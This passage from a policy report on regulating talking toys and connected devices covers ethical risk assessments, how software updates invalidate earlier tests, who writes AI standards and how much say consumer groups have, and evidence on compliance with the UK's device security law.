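| Somebody steals recordings or images of the child | Medium | Deleting personal data immediately after use |
| Investigators cannot find out what caused an accident | High | A secure log inside the bear |
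| Unsustainable materials; parts that nobody can repair; waste that nobody can recycle | Medium for each | Sustainable materials and replaceable, recyclable parts |

A laboratory could test several of these remedies by checking the encryption, confirming that the childminder mode has gone, and looking for the log. The remedy for imagined feelings seems harder to test. Winfield and Winkle give examples of what the bear should never say, such as "I like you" or "Why are you sad?", and a tester could search thousands of conversations for such sentences. But the hazard is what the child believes, and a bear that sighed whenever she put it down might mislead her just as much without saying any of them.

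Two of the remedies also conflict. Winfield and Winkle want the maker to delete personal data immediately, but they also want a log that would let investigators find out how the bear harmed a child. They suggest storing the log only in the bear and keeping just the last few hours. That would help after a fall, but it would be of little use for investigating an attachment that had grown over several weeks.

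*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeated the assessment of the bear and added one of Purrble, a plush toy on sale that is meant to help children calm themselves. Its fast heartbeat slows when a child strokes it. The team found 12 hazards. Some were simple to deal with, such as fur that parents could not wash. Others depended on the family. For example, a child might become anxious when Purrble was unavailable, or other children might treat it as a sign of mental illness and bully the child. The team rated the risk to family relationships as low, medium or high, depending on the circumstances, and left the remedies to further research.

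Winfield and colleagues call the method subjective and note that no agreed measures exist for hazards such as trusting a toy too much or depending on it. They found some of Purrble's hazards only because the team included specialists in psychology, ethics and robotics, and those hazards would have been hard to find from BS 8611 alone. A small toy company may not have such specialists. The team also warns that a toy with every remedy might be harder to sell, and leaves open whether its maker could earn an adequate return.

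The assessments still have practical value, since they led to specific changes a designer could make, including removing a whole function. They used the 2016 edition of BS 8611, which a new edition replaced on 27 March 2023, according to Standards.ie's *BS 8611:2016* (2016). BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes the revision as an update to help users identify ethical risks better. Identifying risks better would help a team notice that a child might believe the bear loves her, but it would not give a tester a way to measure that belief.

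### What an update does to a test

Purrble has no network connection, and its maker cannot change the software after sale. A test of how it behaves therefore stays valid for as long as the toy works, but a family that bought a faulty one could not get it fixed by an update. The talking toy's maker can change its replies overnight, which may correct a harmful reply or introduce one, so an earlier test may no longer be valid.

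Test results for cloud services may be out of date before they appear in print. Scott and colleagues tested four speech systems in 2022 and published the results in 2025. They note that companies update such systems continuously and call their figures a snapshot.

An update can also make a product better on average but worse for a particular group. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* compares three versions of Whisper, from small to large-v3. Error rates for both women and men fell with each larger version. The ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups also fell, from 4.04 to 3.28 and then 3.13. But the ratio between accents fell from 3.23 to 3.15 and then rose to 5.34, mainly because the largest version inserted extra words when transcribing speakers with an Indian accent.

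A toy maker that replaced the middle version with the largest would have good reason to call it an improvement. But if the toy had passed a test that limited the accent ratio to 4, it would now fail, and a new test that covered only ethnic groups would not detect the change.

Repeating a test with every update is practical for speech recognition because the company can play the same recordings to each new version. An outside tester should keep some recordings secret, or engineers may tune the software to the ones they know. Repeating a study of children's attachment to the toy is much harder because it might take months, and the supplier could replace the language model before the researchers had finished.

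In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes automating such checks. Software would compare each new version with numerical limits on performance and safety, and block or reverse any update that broke one. Further checks would cover legal duties and energy and water use. Catapang sets out a plan for evaluating the system but has not yet carried it out.

The idea suits connected devices quite well, with two reservations. First, the toy's maker would need a contract that let it test a new language model before children used it. Second, if the maker also chose the limits, the result would differ little from ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company already sets its own criteria.

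### Why principles work better in medicine

Doctors also work with broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's wishes. Mittelstadt argues that these principles have influenced medical practice because medicine has four features that AI development lacks. He was writing about AI in general, and the argument fits consumer devices better on some points than on others.

The first feature is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers usually work for companies whose main duty is to their shareholders. With the talking toy, no professional has a duty to put the child first. The child may want another story, her parents may want her to sleep, and the maker earns money if they buy the story.

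Medicine also has a long professional history, and its codes have changed in response to scandals, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition. This argument only partly applies to device makers, who have well-established norms on electrical safety and can follow a European standard for electric toys, but have no such tradition yet for how a toy should talk. They make a narrower range of products than AI developers as a whole, so they could agree on specific norms more easily.

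Mittelstadt's third point is that medicine has proven methods for applying its principles, including ethics committees and a large body of past cases. In 2019 he found that methods for designing technology around values, by contrast, were mostly academic and procedural, and that companies might drop them when they got in the way of profit. IEEE 7000 has since given companies a formal method, but it is also procedural, and its published cases offer little evidence that it changed products. His point still largely holds for AI ethics in consumer devices, though not for device security, where standards writers found requirements that a laboratory could test.

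Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and expulsion from a professional association would not stop them from working. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Governments have instead put duties on companies, such as the AI Act's rule that they must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine. This is the most outdated part of his argument, although the legal duties cover only some of the principles and change little for individual engineers.

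Mittelstadt also cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a review of research on codes in general. The review found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and enforced it.

Defenders of principles accept that vague aims cannot govern AI alone, but they argue that principles should not be judged by whether they can be tested. "Do no harm" does not settle what a doctor should do about assisted dying, but it influences what she notices, which options she considers, and how her colleagues judge her. Principles can also improve compliance with precise rules. A doctor who believes in a patient's right to decide will explain an operation properly, whereas one who doesn't may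 settle for a signature on the consent form. On this view, a profession needs shared values as well as enforceable rules, because rules never cover every case.

This is a good argument for principles within a company. No set of rules will cover everything a language model might tell a child, and an engineer who cares about manipulation is more likely to notice a pleading reply that no rule forbids. But the review of codes suggests that publishing a list of principles does not create a culture in which engineers care about such things, and outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a company has one.

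Process standards can make part of that culture visible. Mittelstadt regards ethics as a process that technical fixes cannot complete. He called for documentation, independent audits and more attention to organisations instead of individual developers. ISO/IEC 42001 provides all of these to some extent. If the toy's maker has to record who accepted a 16% failure rate and why, an auditor can at least question the decision. Parents and regulators could too, if the company chose to publish the record.

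Process and outcome requirements therefore suit different aspects of the same toy. A regulator could set limits on speech recognition errors now, even though the first figures will be somewhat arbitrary, and revise them as evidence comes in. There is no agreed measure of a child's attachment to the toy, so for that the regulator could require trials with families and publication of the results.

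## Who writes the standards, and do consumers have a say?

If a standard limits how much more often a talking toy may fail one group of children than another, a committee decides whether that limit is, say, 1.5 times or 2.5 times. Committee members come mainly from companies, consultancies, universities and public bodies. Consumer groups can join much of the work, but they usually have no vote in the committees that matter most for AI.

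### From first draft to final vote

IEEE, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC develop standards in much the same way, differing mainly in who votes. At each, a working group of experts writes a draft, other members comment, and the group revises it.

At IEEE, people or organisations sign up to vote on a particular standard. At least 75% of them must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. A parents' association that paid its dues could vote on a standard for talking toys on the same terms as a toy company.

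At ISO and IEC, experts draft the standards and countries vote on them through their national standards bodies. A text moves from committee draft to draft international standard, and often to a final draft. The draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A parents' association that wanted to change a toy standard would have to persuade its national body, which also hears from toy companies.

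CEN and CENELEC put each draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national members then normally hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. The European Commission described this procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Much of the influence comes earlier, when drafting begins. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, described the process for *Bias baked in* (2025), published by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates lobbying. Shrishak says that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy as a starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.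 If a toy maker's policy became the first draft of a standard on talking toys, for example, a parents' association would have to propose amendments to it.

### Consumer seats without votes

ISO has a consumer policy committee, COPOLCO, which advises the rest of the organisation. A COPOLCO task group wrote a review of AI, consulted members on its recommendations in late 2024 and put the text to an internal ballot in spring 2025. COPOLCO recommends that the technical committees consider consumers' needs and protection when they develop AI standards, and gives them a collection of laws and guidance to draw on, including UNESCO's tool for assessing ethical impact, which has sections on safety, privacy and data protection.

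The review also describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the centrepiece of ISO's work on AI. This is a surprising choice for a consumer committee because certification to that standard doesn't cover the product a consumer buys. COPOLCO can only advise, and the committee that writes AI standards can reject its advice.

Consumers International has a more direct route as a formal liaison of SC 42. It can comment on drafts and send experts to meetings, but only national bodies can vote.

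In Europe, the main consumer voice is ANEC, an association that represents consumers in standards work. EU law entitles small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers to representation, and the EU pays one organisation to speak for each. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. The European Commission reports that ANEC has experts in every working group of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, and that it set up a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ANEC also contributed to EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

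ANEC has no vote on that standard or any other from JTC 21. It can still persuade people in the working groups, where members look for consensus before the national bodies vote. The representative for small businesses even leads the group on risk and quality management. But the work takes time and specialist knowledge. An expert from another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

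ANEC's position in Europe does not automatically admit it to ISO and IEC meetings, where some of the European texts originate. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part at both levels would require twice the resources. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two European bodies had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards. Faster drafting helps companies waiting for the standards, but it is harder on an organisation with a handful of experts.

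### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. They added people named in others' posts and a few found through conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143 names.

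Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei and two from Amazon, while most European companies had only one. They also examined three national committees that publish their membership. These committees decide how their countries vote.

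| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, Europe | 143 identified | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR, France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI, Britain | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

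The LinkedIn method has obvious weaknesses, since the researchers could not confirm every membership and some members do not mention the committee online. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias between types of member, but consultants, for example, have a commercial reason to advertise such work. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the 57 unidentified experts worked.

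In that response, the Commission acknowledged that industry experts were still the majority. It defended this as a feature of highly technical work, and said that civil society had clearly more experts in JTC 21 than in committees for other safety laws. A year later, however, after JTC 21's group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, the Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

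The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample of 143 people counted as independents, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%, and the sample would support the Commission's claim. The Commission did not explain who counts as independent or how many members replied, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. Consultants may also have large technology companies as clients, and they do not have to disclose this publicly.

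Membership figures are a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Large companies can also join the national bodies of several countries. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national body's agreed position but can influence it beforehand.

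JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed when the researchers questioned him that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can. He also said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Most of the other critics the researchers quote are anonymous or work for campaign groups, so their accounts show what some participants experienced but not how common those experiences were.

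### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test of company influence is the dispute over whether Europe should use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard for the AI Act. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees described "a big push" from large American technology companies to adopt it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the European committee's editor for the same subject.

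Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act concerns products. They also disagreed about the meaning of risk. The European Commission said that ISO means risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert on both committees feared that companies could use ISO's definition to weigh people's rights against profit. The toy's maker might then see a bedtime plea that upsets a child but sells more stories as partly an opportunity.

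JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary, which led to EN 18286. The companies did not get the standard they wanted, partly because the Commission could refuse to give it legal effect. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some interviewees suspected that the delay suited the large companies. No comparable authority reviews ISO's AI standards before publication, so consumer groups have less help at ISO.

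### Can a technical committee settle questions of rights?

Until the AI Act, harmonised standards mostly covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The Act is the first law to rely on them for fundamental rights as well. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk AI should protect people's rights. For example, the Act requires the risks that remain in a high-risk system to be acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a system will wrongly reject disabled applicants, but they are neither trained nor elected to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

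ANEC argues that harmonised standards should deal with technical matters and not define fundamental rights or ethical principles. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation likewise objects to letting private organisations with a financial interest in the result make decisions about rights. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (2023), a study ANEC and BEUC commissioned from the law professor Hans-W. Micklitz, includes "red lines" on what may be standardised among its options for amending EU law. Micklitz, who writes in a personal capacity, does not want to abolish the system. He starts from the premise that standards have no viable alternative and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise.

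The European Commission defends the system by arguing that elected legislators still set the aims. Since 1985, EU product laws have laid down essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. For AI, seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems but do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several faults, including in how detailed the requirements were. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it in the Official Journal and write its own specifications instead. The European Parliament and member states can also object after citation.

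These safeguards work well when the law is specific but less well when it is vague, because the Commission checks whether a standard satisfies the law and, if it does, leaves the technical content alone. If a law required only that a toy understand all children "appropriately", a limit of 1.5 and a limit of 2.5 might both pass the Commission's review, and the committee that chose between them would in effect have decided how much unequal treatment is lawful.

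It would be better if legislators or a regulator chose such a limit after public consultation and the committee specified how to measure it. Consumer groups would still need a place on the committee, because the choice of measure can also determine whether a product passes.

### One standard for many moral traditions

Even with a fairer mix of companies and consumer groups, international standards would face the objection that people in different countries disagree about values. The principle sets already reflect some of these differences. IEEE acknowledges in *Ethically Aligned Design* that its principles may lean towards the Western ethics most common among its members and most accessible in English-language discussions. The book discusses Buddhism, Shinto and Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that puts relationships before the individual. But as Lewis and colleagues point out, it gives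 no guidance on what to do when these traditions lead to different answers.

Lewis and colleagues describe how countries also dispute the content of human rights, which might seem to offer common ground. At a UN conference in Vienna in 1993, Singapore's delegation criticised the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as too centred on one culture. Asian governments accepted that rights are universal, but wanted to interpret them in light of each region's history and religion. Supporters of this view often put the community before the individual and emphasise respect for elders.

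Two countries might disagree about what a talking toy should do with a child's secret. Suppose a girl tells the toy something she does not want her grandmother, who is raising her, to know. A committee that started from the child's privacy might require the toy to keep the conversation out of the family's app, while one that started from duties within the family might require the conversation to appear there. A rule that left the choice to each manufacturer would suit both countries, but it would give the girl no definite protection in either.

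When ISO's experts began work on ethics in 2019, they had to stay neutral on values, so they could not easily use the principles from the OECD, the EU's expert group or IEEE. They considered building on ISO 26000, an older standard on social responsibility that ISO's members had already accepted. Lewis and colleagues sorted the statements in the three sets of principles under that standard's headings, sometimes placing a statement under more than one. This revealed gaps in the principles without requiring agreement on values. Consumer issues received 54 entries, labour practices 10 and fair operating practices, which include fair competition, only 4.

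Lewis and colleagues suggest standardising the terms and structures that companies and countries use to describe their ethical choices, while letting the choices differ. This seems a realistic aim for a worldwide body. For instance, a shop could more easily compare two toys' rules on family access, but neither toy would have to become more private. JTC 21, by contrast, is meant to support primarily EU laws, principles and values, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

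Trade law gives this question practical consequences. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country can still adopt stricter rules for talking toys, but it may have to justify them to its trading partners. An AI standard from Geneva can therefore affect countries that had no experts on the committee that wrote it.

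In December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) issued a joint statement in Seoul, committing to pay more attention to human rights and the social effects of technology and to involve more kinds of people in their work. More participants from Africa and Asia would make a standard's claim to be international more credible, but would probably also make it harder to agree on a precise ethical requirement.

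### Access to standards and to the people behind them

Most standards bodies sell their documents, and the income helps pay for the system. A company can treat the price as a minor expense, but a parent who wants to know what a certificate means is unlikely to buy the standard. IEEE lets anyone read several of its AI ethics standards, including IEEE 7000, for free through its GET programme.

A court case improved access to standards in the EU. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. On 5 March 2024 the court ruled that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

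The European Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. On that reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026, while drafts and minutes remain closed. The ruling doesn't require ISO to provide ISO/IEC 42001 for free, which is not a harmonised standard for the Act.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court did not decide whether the public may see minutes or lists of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025, asking for the experts' affiliations, the minutes, the working documents and the names of consultants' clients. The Commission replied that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those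 for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but it does not explain why their employees' affiliations should be secret.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that it reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her suggestions are not binding. A parents' association can now ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who wrote it or the companies they work for.

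## How did device security move from voluntary principles to law, and did makers comply?

Device security rules began much as AI ethics rules did, with a government's list of voluntary aims. In 2018 the UK published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of connected devices. By 2024 three of them were legally binding in the UK. Australia has since adopted the same three into law, and the EU has passed a much broader law.

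### From 13 guidelines to three rules

The UK's digital ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre wrote the code after comparing existing recommendations and standards, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. (IoT, the "Internet of Things", means connected devices.) ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and into the European standard EN 303 645 in June 2020. The standard has 13 sets of requirements that mirror the code, and both were voluntary for makers.

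The UK government introduced a bill in November 2021, and a year later Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act. Many of the manufacturers that answered the government's consultations said they would rather be regulated than compete on security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*. This preference makes sense because shoppers cannot see how secure a device is, so a maker that spends money on security may lose sales to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

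The rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The UK government's guidance page, *Regulations*, explains that they are based on the code's top three principles. A maker must:

- avoid universal default passwords and passwords that are easy to guess
- publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state when people who report one will get an acknowledgement and progress updates
- publish the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates

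The law covers most connected consumer products, including talking toys. It exempts laptops, medical devices and smart meters, but not tablets designed only for children under 14. Importers and shops also have duties, and every product needs a statement of compliance. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

### Why these three could become checks

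A tester can check the password rule by comparing the passwords supplied with two units of the same toy, and anyone can check the other two rules on the maker's website. None of the three requires a numerical threshold, unlike a rule limiting how much more often a toy may fail one group of children than another.

A regulator would have had to make such a choice before enforcing several of the other ten guidelines. For example, the code asks makers to build devices that can cope with power cuts and lost connections, and to make it easy for people to delete their personal data. The regulator would have to decide how long an outage a toy must withstand, or how many menus a parent may have to go through to delete data.

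The government avoided a similar choice on updates by requiring makers only to publish how long they will update software, not to keep it updated as the code recommends. A company that promises just one year of updates can comply if it says so clearly. The password rule is therefore the only one of the three that changes the device itself.

Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, except for the support period. They found it hard to commit to a date when their parts and software came from many suppliers. Some were also unsure whether the law covered products that connect only by Bluetooth, or what a statement of compliance should look like. The Act requires this "document" to "accompany" the product but defines neither word, so each company must decide whether a web page will do. Rules on what a toy may say to a child will raise many more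 such doubts because they are less simple.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's rules contain the same three requirements and apply to devices made on or after 4 March 2026. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices* says the rules closely follow both the British regulations and the first three principles of EN 303 645. Smartphones are exempt in Australia but not in Britain.

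Australia's law applies according to when a product was made, which also avoided a problem that worried manufacturers in Britain. The British law covers any product still on sale, and companies told DSIT that they might have to scrap stock already in warehouses. The Australian regulator first encourages a company to comply, and can then issue a compliance notice, a stop notice and finally a recall notice. If the company ignores the recall notice, the department may publish the company's name and the risks its product poses.

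The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, not only consumer devices. It requires security throughout a product's design and life, and a CE mark to show that the product conforms. According to *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* (Roberts, 2026), the duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting applies from 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The first notice of such a flaw is due within 24 hours and a follow-up within 72.

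Because the Act is so broad, its effect depends heavily on the standards that support it. CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on how companies should handle reports of security flaws. Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, criticised the draft for accepting an ordinary customer service address as the contact point, which it says has been disastrous for researchers. Some requirements in the draft also apply only "where appropriate", which lets manufacturers decide that they don't apply. Copper Horse suspects that no security researchers helped to write the draft. A standards committee can therefore weaken a legal duty even in device security, where the aims are fairly clear.

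### Eight years of checking websites

Copper Horse also has the best evidence on whether makers comply. Every year since 2018, it has selected makers whose connected devices sell well at large retailers worldwide and searched their websites for a way to report security flaws. In the eighth and latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) found that 199 of 491 makers (40.53%) provided one in 2025.

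The consultancy is not a neutral observer. Its chief executive, David Rogers, was one of two people who led the work on the British law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. But it publishes all its data, and anyone can check the same websites.

The share rose every year from 9.70% in 2018 to 27.11% in 2022, fell to 23.99% in 2023, then rose to 35.59% in 2024 and 40.53% in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures show that the average yearly gain nearly tripled, from 2.9 percentage points up to 2023 to 8.3 points afterwards.

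However, the fall in 2023 came from a change in the sample. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023) added 121 makers that year, only six of which had a policy on reporting flaws. Among the makers already in the sample, the share with a policy rose to 31.08%. On that basis, the gain up to 2023 was about 4.3 points a year, close to the 4.9 points between 2024 and 2025. The only unusual year was 2024, when the share rose by 11.6 points.

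### Did the law cause the jump?

The British rules took effect in April 2024, and Neve and Rogers (2024) published their figures in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that November, so the timing is consistent with the rules having contributed to the jump. The sample had changed again, with 34 makers added and 22 entries removed, but this cannot explain the whole jump. Even if all 34 new makers had policies, there would still be 129 policies among the makers already in the sample, compared with at most 107 the year before.

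The content of the policies is better evidence. The British law requires makers to tell people when they will get a response, and Copper Horse has used that requirement as a stricter test since 2020.

| Year | Makers checked | Any policy | Policy with response times | Policy without response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 332 | 90 (27.11%) | 34 (10.24%) | 56 |
| 2023 | 446 | 107 (23.99%) | 42 (9.42%) | 65 |
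| 2024 | 458 | 163 (35.59%) | 97 (21.18%) | 66 |
| 2025 | 491 | 199 (40.53%) | 136 (27.70%) | 63 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the number of policies with response times grew by about as much as the number without. In 2024 the total rose by 56, and policies with response times accounted for 55 of that increase. They also accounted for all the growth in 2025. This suggests that makers were responding to the law. If they had only been catching up with good practice, policies without response times should have increased too, as they did before the law.

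Some makers also name the law on their websites. Casio offered no way to report security flaws in 2023, but by 2024 it had a page called "PSTI Report a Vulnerability". TP-Link, Logitech and several others published statements of compliance. Hoover announced that it would block new users from one of its apps starting 29 April 2024 because of the legislation. This is one of the few documented effects on a product, though lawmakers are unlikely to have intended it.

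The regional figures also suggest that the British law had an effect, but less clearly. Among makers based in Europe, the share with a policy rose from 18.81% in 2023 to 39.83% in 2024, a gain of 21 points. North American makers gained 8.5 points and Asian makers 9.2. European makers probably sell more in Britain than the others do, but they were also preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act, so the British law may not be the only cause. The European group also grew from 101 makers to 118, and some of the newcomers may already have had policies.

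Copper Horse also checks the makers of popular devices at particular shops. The table includes only shops that it visited in all three years.

| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Five shops in the EU | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three shops in the United States | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

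The British shops improved most in the year the law took effect, although with so few makers the difference could be chance. A year later the American shops improved by far more, even though the US had no comparable national law. Much of the American improvement is probably due to a change of method. Copper Horse counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but capped the number at 15 in 2025, which would have left out many obscure brands.

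The law probably caused a good part of the 2024 jump, but it did not speed up adoption for long. Panesar and colleagues expected adoption to accelerate in 2025, with more laws on the way, but found that it did not. They estimate that, at the current pace, all makers will have a policy by about 2040.

New companies are one reason for the slow progress. Only 16 of the 68 makers that joined the sample in 2025 had a policy, and without those 68 the share would have been about 43%. A few makers also did worse than before. Tefal prints the address of its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

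These figures don't measure compliance with the British law, because the sample is worldwide and a maker that sells nothing in Britain has no duty under that law. They also count each maker once, however much it sells, so makers with a policy probably sell well over 40% of devices. The results depend heavily on which makers are sampled. *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, a survey by the American group Consumer Reports, found that of 75 makers of popular connected devices, only 28% lacked an easily found way to report a flaw.

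A policy also does not guarantee that the maker will fix a flaw. Casio's new page passed the stricter test even though outsiders could not access the form on it. The barbecue maker Weber seems to have adopted a policy because of the new laws, yet it answered only 33% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the company that runs its reporting service. The fitness company Peloton answered 11% within the recommended times. Some of the newer policies are in the legal section of a website, where researchers may not think to look.

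### What makers say and what they publish

To study compliance, DSIT commissioned a telephone survey that ran up to the month the law took effect. The researchers identified 394 manufacturers, but only 33 took part. Some of the others were reluctant to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply.

Of the 33, 58% said they had already introduced a contact for reporting flaws in all their products, 52% had dealt with passwords, and 27% had published support periods. For each requirement, at least 85% thought they were likely to meet it by the deadline.

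The researchers then looked for public evidence on 70 companies. They found a suitable contact for only 24 of them. They judged 32 of the 70 compliant or "somewhat compliant" on passwords, and could not establish whether 34 had published a support period. The two sets of figures probably differ mainly because of which companies responded, since a company that has done nothing about security has little reason to discuss it with a government contractor.

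The British consumer organisation Which? checked brands' support periods within days of the law taking effect. *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that 76 of 128 brands (59%) had published a clear support period. Another 23 had a policy that Which? considered unclear, often because it gave a length of time without an end date. Which? found no policy for the remaining 29 and got no answer from them. The law was new, but companies had known the final rules since September 2023.

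Among the brands that did publish a support period, the length varied widely. Bosch and Miele promised ten years of updates for their tumble dryers, and Beko promised one. For baby monitors, VTech's four years from purchase was the longest. Many brands counted from the product's launch, so a family that bought a model three years after its launch would get only two years of a five-year support period. The regulations have made brands easier to compare, for shoppers who think to look, but they don't require longer support or forbid counting from launch.

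Which? blamed the government for defining the rules too loosely and the regulator for not giving companies clear guidance.

### A regulator that prefers advice

The regulator is the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which also enforces British rules on products such as tumble dryers and fireworks. In the year to March 2026, OPSS assessed more than 100 connected products and checked more than 200 makers' policies on reporting flaws, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It bought some of the products, including technology for children, to test them.

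When OPSS found a breach, it took what it calls a proportionate approach to support corrective action. In its account of this work, OPSS mentions no fines, stop notices or recalls, and does not say how many products failed. The list of enforcement actions that OPSS has published since October 2025 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for connected device security.

OPSS does enforce other product rules. In the same year, it served nine notices that stopped companies from supplying toughened glass without the right tests and paperwork. For connected devices, it says it is still building evidence for future enforcement. That would be reasonable in a law's first year or so, but a small company that makes a cheap camera and ignores the rules has so far faced little risk of enforcement.

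Public evidence of compliance is weakest for the password rule, the one that affects the device itself. Copper Horse and Which? looked at what companies publish, and DSIT relied on interviews and public documents. OPSS has bought and tested devices, but its report does not give the password results. Nobody outside the regulator can therefore say how many devices on sale in Britain still share a default password.

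The government is now conducting an interim review of the law. In August 2026 it invited manufacturers, importers and retailers to discuss costs, difficulties, effects on consumers and how Britain should respond to the Cyber Resilience Act, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). The published topics do not include fines or the lack of them.

### Labels as an alternative

Makers can also improve without a law if their customers insist on it. Copper Horse tracks a separate group of 48 companies that make connected devices for businesses. The British rules on consumer products do not cover these devices, but in 2025, 44 of the companies gave people a way to report flaws. Large business customers employ people who know what to ask a supplier, while parents buying toys generally don't know what to ask. The UK government is still considering regulation for business devices, because respondents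 to its *Call for views on enterprise connected device security* said that it needed to go beyond voluntary adoption.

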